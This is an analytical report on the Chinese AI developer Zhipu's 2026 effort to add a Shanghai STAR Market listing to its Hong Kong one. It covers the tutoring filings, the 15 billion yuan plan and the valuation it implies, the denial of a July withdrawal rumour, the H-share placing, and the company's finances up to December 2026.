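On 26 January 2026, 18 days after the Hong Kong listing, the newspaper National Business Daily reported in a headline that the CSRC had updated the progress of Zhipu's tutoring, and asked whether the company was now pursuing both markets at once. The headline appears among the related articles under 可's *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (2026). The update was probably CICC's report on the last quarter of 2025, which was due by 15 January. Such reports are routine, but this one would mean that CICC was still working on the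 mainland listing after the Hong Kong one.

On 13 February, TMTPost's *Zhipu Files New IPO Registration Guidance* (2026) reported that Zhipu had withdrawn its old registration and completed a new one, and that the company wanted to speed up its STAR Market application. The tutors for the new registration were CICC and Guotai Haitong, a large Shanghai securities firm. TMTPost called Guotai Haitong by its former name, Guotai Junan, which it used before merging with a rival, Haitong.

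TMTPost gave no reason for the new registration. The most likely reason is the change in tutoring firms, because the tutoring rules require a firm that takes over from another to register again, and the Beijing bureau may have treated an additional firm the same way. The choice of the STAR Market is a weaker explanation, because the 2025 filing did not choose a market and so needed no correction on that point.

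Zhipu lost little time by registering again. If Guotai Haitong endorsed CICC's earlier work, the ten months since April 2025 could still have counted toward the three-month minimum. Even without them, the 124 days between the February report and the next public step on 17 June exceeded that minimum.

### CICC's departure

In February CICC went from being the sole tutor to one of two, according to Tiger Brokers' *AI Firm's Stock Soars 138% in Five Days, A-Share Listing Advances*. Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026) reported on 18 June that Guotai Haitong was the tutor and that CICC had ended its tutoring earlier, but gave no date or reason for CICC's exit.

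On 1 June, Zhipu's board proposed Guotai Haitong as sponsor and lead underwriter of the mainland offering, so CICC had probably left by then or was at least leaving. CICC therefore lost the more valuable part of the work. It may have left because Zhipu preferred the other bank, because of a conflict of interest or because of a disagreement over terms. Nothing in the public record makes any of these reasons more likely than the others.

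### The 15 billion yuan plan

Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) sets out the board's proposal. Zhipu would sell only new shares, equal to 2 to 8 percent of its share capital after the issue. An over-allotment option could increase the number of new shares by up to 15 percent.

Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds on three things:

| Use | Amount (billion yuan) |
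| --- | --- |
| General-purpose foundation models | 12 |
| A platform selling access to its models | 2 |
| Working capital | 1 |

A Reuters report carried by RTHK, *Zhipu joins Shanghai listing race as AI appetite booms* (2026), said that Zhipu did not disclose how much it planned to raise. The main terms of the offering give no total, but the listed projects add up to 15 billion yuan. Securities Times' *智谱“回A”再进一步，三个交易日涨超50%* described this as a maximum, but it is better read as a budget, since the proposal allows Zhipu to put any surplus into its main business and to cover any shortfall with its own money or loans.

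Zhipu wanted to raise a large sum for the mainland market, about a third of the $6.7 billion that Reuters counted for all domestic IPOs in China in the year to 22 May. The timing was good, however. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on the board, had risen 22 percent since January, and the robot maker Unitree won the Shanghai exchange's approval for its IPO on the day of Zhipu's board meeting.

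Zhipu told shareholders that a second listing would broaden its sources of finance and improve its reputation. Bamboo Works thought the STAR Market also offered more policy support. It noted that mainland investors had often valued chip companies more highly than Hong Kong investors had, but did not think Zhipu was seeking a higher valuation, because Hong Kong investors already valued the company extremely highly.

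### What the plan implied about Zhipu's value

The proposal set no share price. But the amount of money and the number of shares together imply one, because selling 2 percent of a company for 15 billion yuan values the whole company at 750 billion. The table ignores issuing costs and the over-allotment option, and converts at about HK$1.16 to the yuan:

| | At 2 percent | At 8 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
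| New A shares | 9,098,838 | 38,768,964 |
| Total shares afterwards | 454,941,928 | 484,612,054 |
| Price per share | 1,649 yuan (HK$1,910) | 387 yuan (HK$450) |
| Value of the company | 750 billion yuan (HK$870 billion) | 187.5 billion yuan (HK$218 billion) |

The 2 percent end implied a valuation close to the market's highest at the time. On 29 May, the last trading day before the board meeting, Zhipu's Hong Kong shares reached a record HK$1,993, valuing the company at more than HK$880 billion, according to Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). At the 8 percent end, Zhipu could still raise the full amount if its share price fell by roughly three quarters.

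Zhipu and its underwriter would set the A-share price after asking institutional investors for bids. That price could differ from the Hong Kong price, since the same company's A and H shares often trade at different prices, but the Hong Kong price is still the obvious starting point for the bids.

### Acceptance and approval in June

On 17 June the status of Zhipu's tutoring on the CSRC's website changed to "tutoring acceptance". The label alone does not show whether the Beijing bureau had finished its final check or just started it. Zhipu released a new model, GLM-5.2, the same day, and its shares closed at HK$1,660.

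A day later the exchange removed one of the obstacles Zhipu had faced in 2025 by publishing guidelines for applying the STAR Market's fifth listing standard to developers of large AI models (Shanghai Stock Exchange, *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set*, 2026). Zhipu had also become a stronger candidate under the fourth standard, because its 2025 revenue was more than twice the required 300 million yuan.

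Shareholders approved the offering at the annual general meeting on 22 June. That day the shares rose as high as HK$2,980 before closing at HK$2,410, which took Zhipu's market value above HK$1 trillion. The South China Morning Post attributed part of the rise to a favourable note from JPMorgan about the company's future revenue.

### The reports of a withdrawal in July

In early July some media reported that Zhipu had withdrawn the tutoring filing for its A-share offering. The company denied this on 7 July in a voluntary announcement under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. It called the articles inaccurate, said they did not reflect "the actual sequence of events" and suspected malicious speculation. In its Chinese statement, the company reportedly used harsher language, calling the articles seriously at odds with the facts.

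Zhipu did withdraw a registration, but five months earlier, and a new one had replaced it. The July announcement does not mention this. A reporter who found the old entry on the CSRC's website could have mistaken it for a new event, which would fit the company's complaint about the sequence. CICC's departure may have added to the confusion, since a tutor that ends its agreement has to withdraw its registration. Both explanations are guesses, because the announcement does not name the articles or say how they were wrong.

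Zhipu's denial is convincing on the main point. The company said the tutoring was complete and referred readers to the CSRC's website, where they could check. Several news outlets had also reported the acceptance stage three weeks earlier. Zhipu had good reason to respond quickly, because it was about to sell a large number of new shares in Hong Kong and a rumour about a failed mainland listing could have lowered the price.

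### More money from Hong Kong

Two days after the denial, Zhipu arranged to sell up to 19.78 million new H shares at HK$1,588 each, 13 percent below the previous day's close. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) describes the sale as a placing, in which an agent finds a small number of professional investors to buy the shares. If the agent placed all the shares, Zhipu would receive about HK$31.4 billion (roughly 27 billion yuan) before costs. That is more than six times what its Hong Kong IPO had raised and 1.8 times the budget for the Shanghai offering.

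Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that Zhipu's share price rose by as much as 9 percent that morning, to HK$1,989, even though selling new shares at a discount often pushes a company's share price down. Cao wrote that it was increasingly common for Chinese technology companies to sell more shares soon after listing.

The placing was also much faster than a mainland IPO. Zhipu signed the agreement before trading opened on 9 July and expected to complete the sale on 13 July. It needed no new vote because shareholders had authorised the board in June to issue up to 89.2 million shares. If all the placing shares were sold, the board could issue another 69.4 million under the same authority.

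Zhipu's cash needs had evidently grown. It had HK$2.84 billion of its IPO money left on 29 May but only HK$308 million 32 days later. It had therefore spent about HK$2.5 billion, more than in the nearly five months before. Some of this may have been large one-off payments, but the spending weakens the argument Bamboo Works made in June, based on the 29 May balance, that the Shanghai plan reflected competition and long-term planning more than any immediate need for cash.

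The business was also growing quickly. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), issued under Zhipu's new English name, reports half-year revenue of 954 million yuan, five times that of the same period in 2025. The net loss fell from 2,358 million to 2,072 million yuan, or from 12.4 to 2.2 yuan for each yuan of revenue. A mainland reviewer would still ask when the losses will end, but Zhipu could give a better answer than a year earlier. Customers paying for access to its models over the internet supplied 86.5 percent of revenue, and the 2 billion yuan platform in the Shanghai plan would serve this business.

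### The position in December 2026

Zhipu's monthly share return for November lists only H shares and unlisted shares, so the company had not completed a mainland offering by then. It is unclear whether the Shanghai exchange has accepted an application. The return doesn't show this, because an applicant has no A shares until the review and the offering are complete.

The placing agreement may have caused some delay. For 60 days after the placing closed, Zhipu could not sell or offer new shares, or announce plans to do so, without the placing agent's written consent. The agreement made exceptions for the placing itself and for employee share schemes, but not for A shares. If the placing closed on schedule, this restriction ended on 11 September.

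Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) gave Zhipu's share price as HK$1,230 on 1 September, about half its closing price on the day of the shareholders' meeting. At that price, and assuming a full placing, Zhipu would have to sell about 14 million A shares, or 3 percent of the enlarged company, to raise 15 billion yuan. That is still near the bottom of the approved range. The price would have to fall by nearly another two thirds before selling 8 percent would raise less than 15 billion yuan.

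The A-share offering would slightly further dilute the voting bloc led by Tang Jie and Liu Debing. The July placing document confirms the identities of the bloc's eight members and dates their agreement to 5 April 2023. They held 29.8 percent of the company before the placing and would hold 28.6 percent after it. The A-share offering would reduce that to between 26.3 and 28.0 percent, depending on its size.

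With the placing money, Zhipu needs the Shanghai offering less urgently than it did in June. But it expects to spend all of that money by the end of 2027, or around 1.5 billion yuan a month. Its research and development cost about 355 million yuan a month in the first half of 2026. If spending rises that much, Zhipu will need new funds fairly soon, from Shanghai or from another share sale in Hong Kong.

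The shareholders' approval of the mainland plan expires on 22 June 2027, and the bureau's completion letter should expire at about the same time. Shareholders can vote to renew their approval, but if Zhipu has not applied to the exchange before the letter expires, it will have to go through tutoring a third time.
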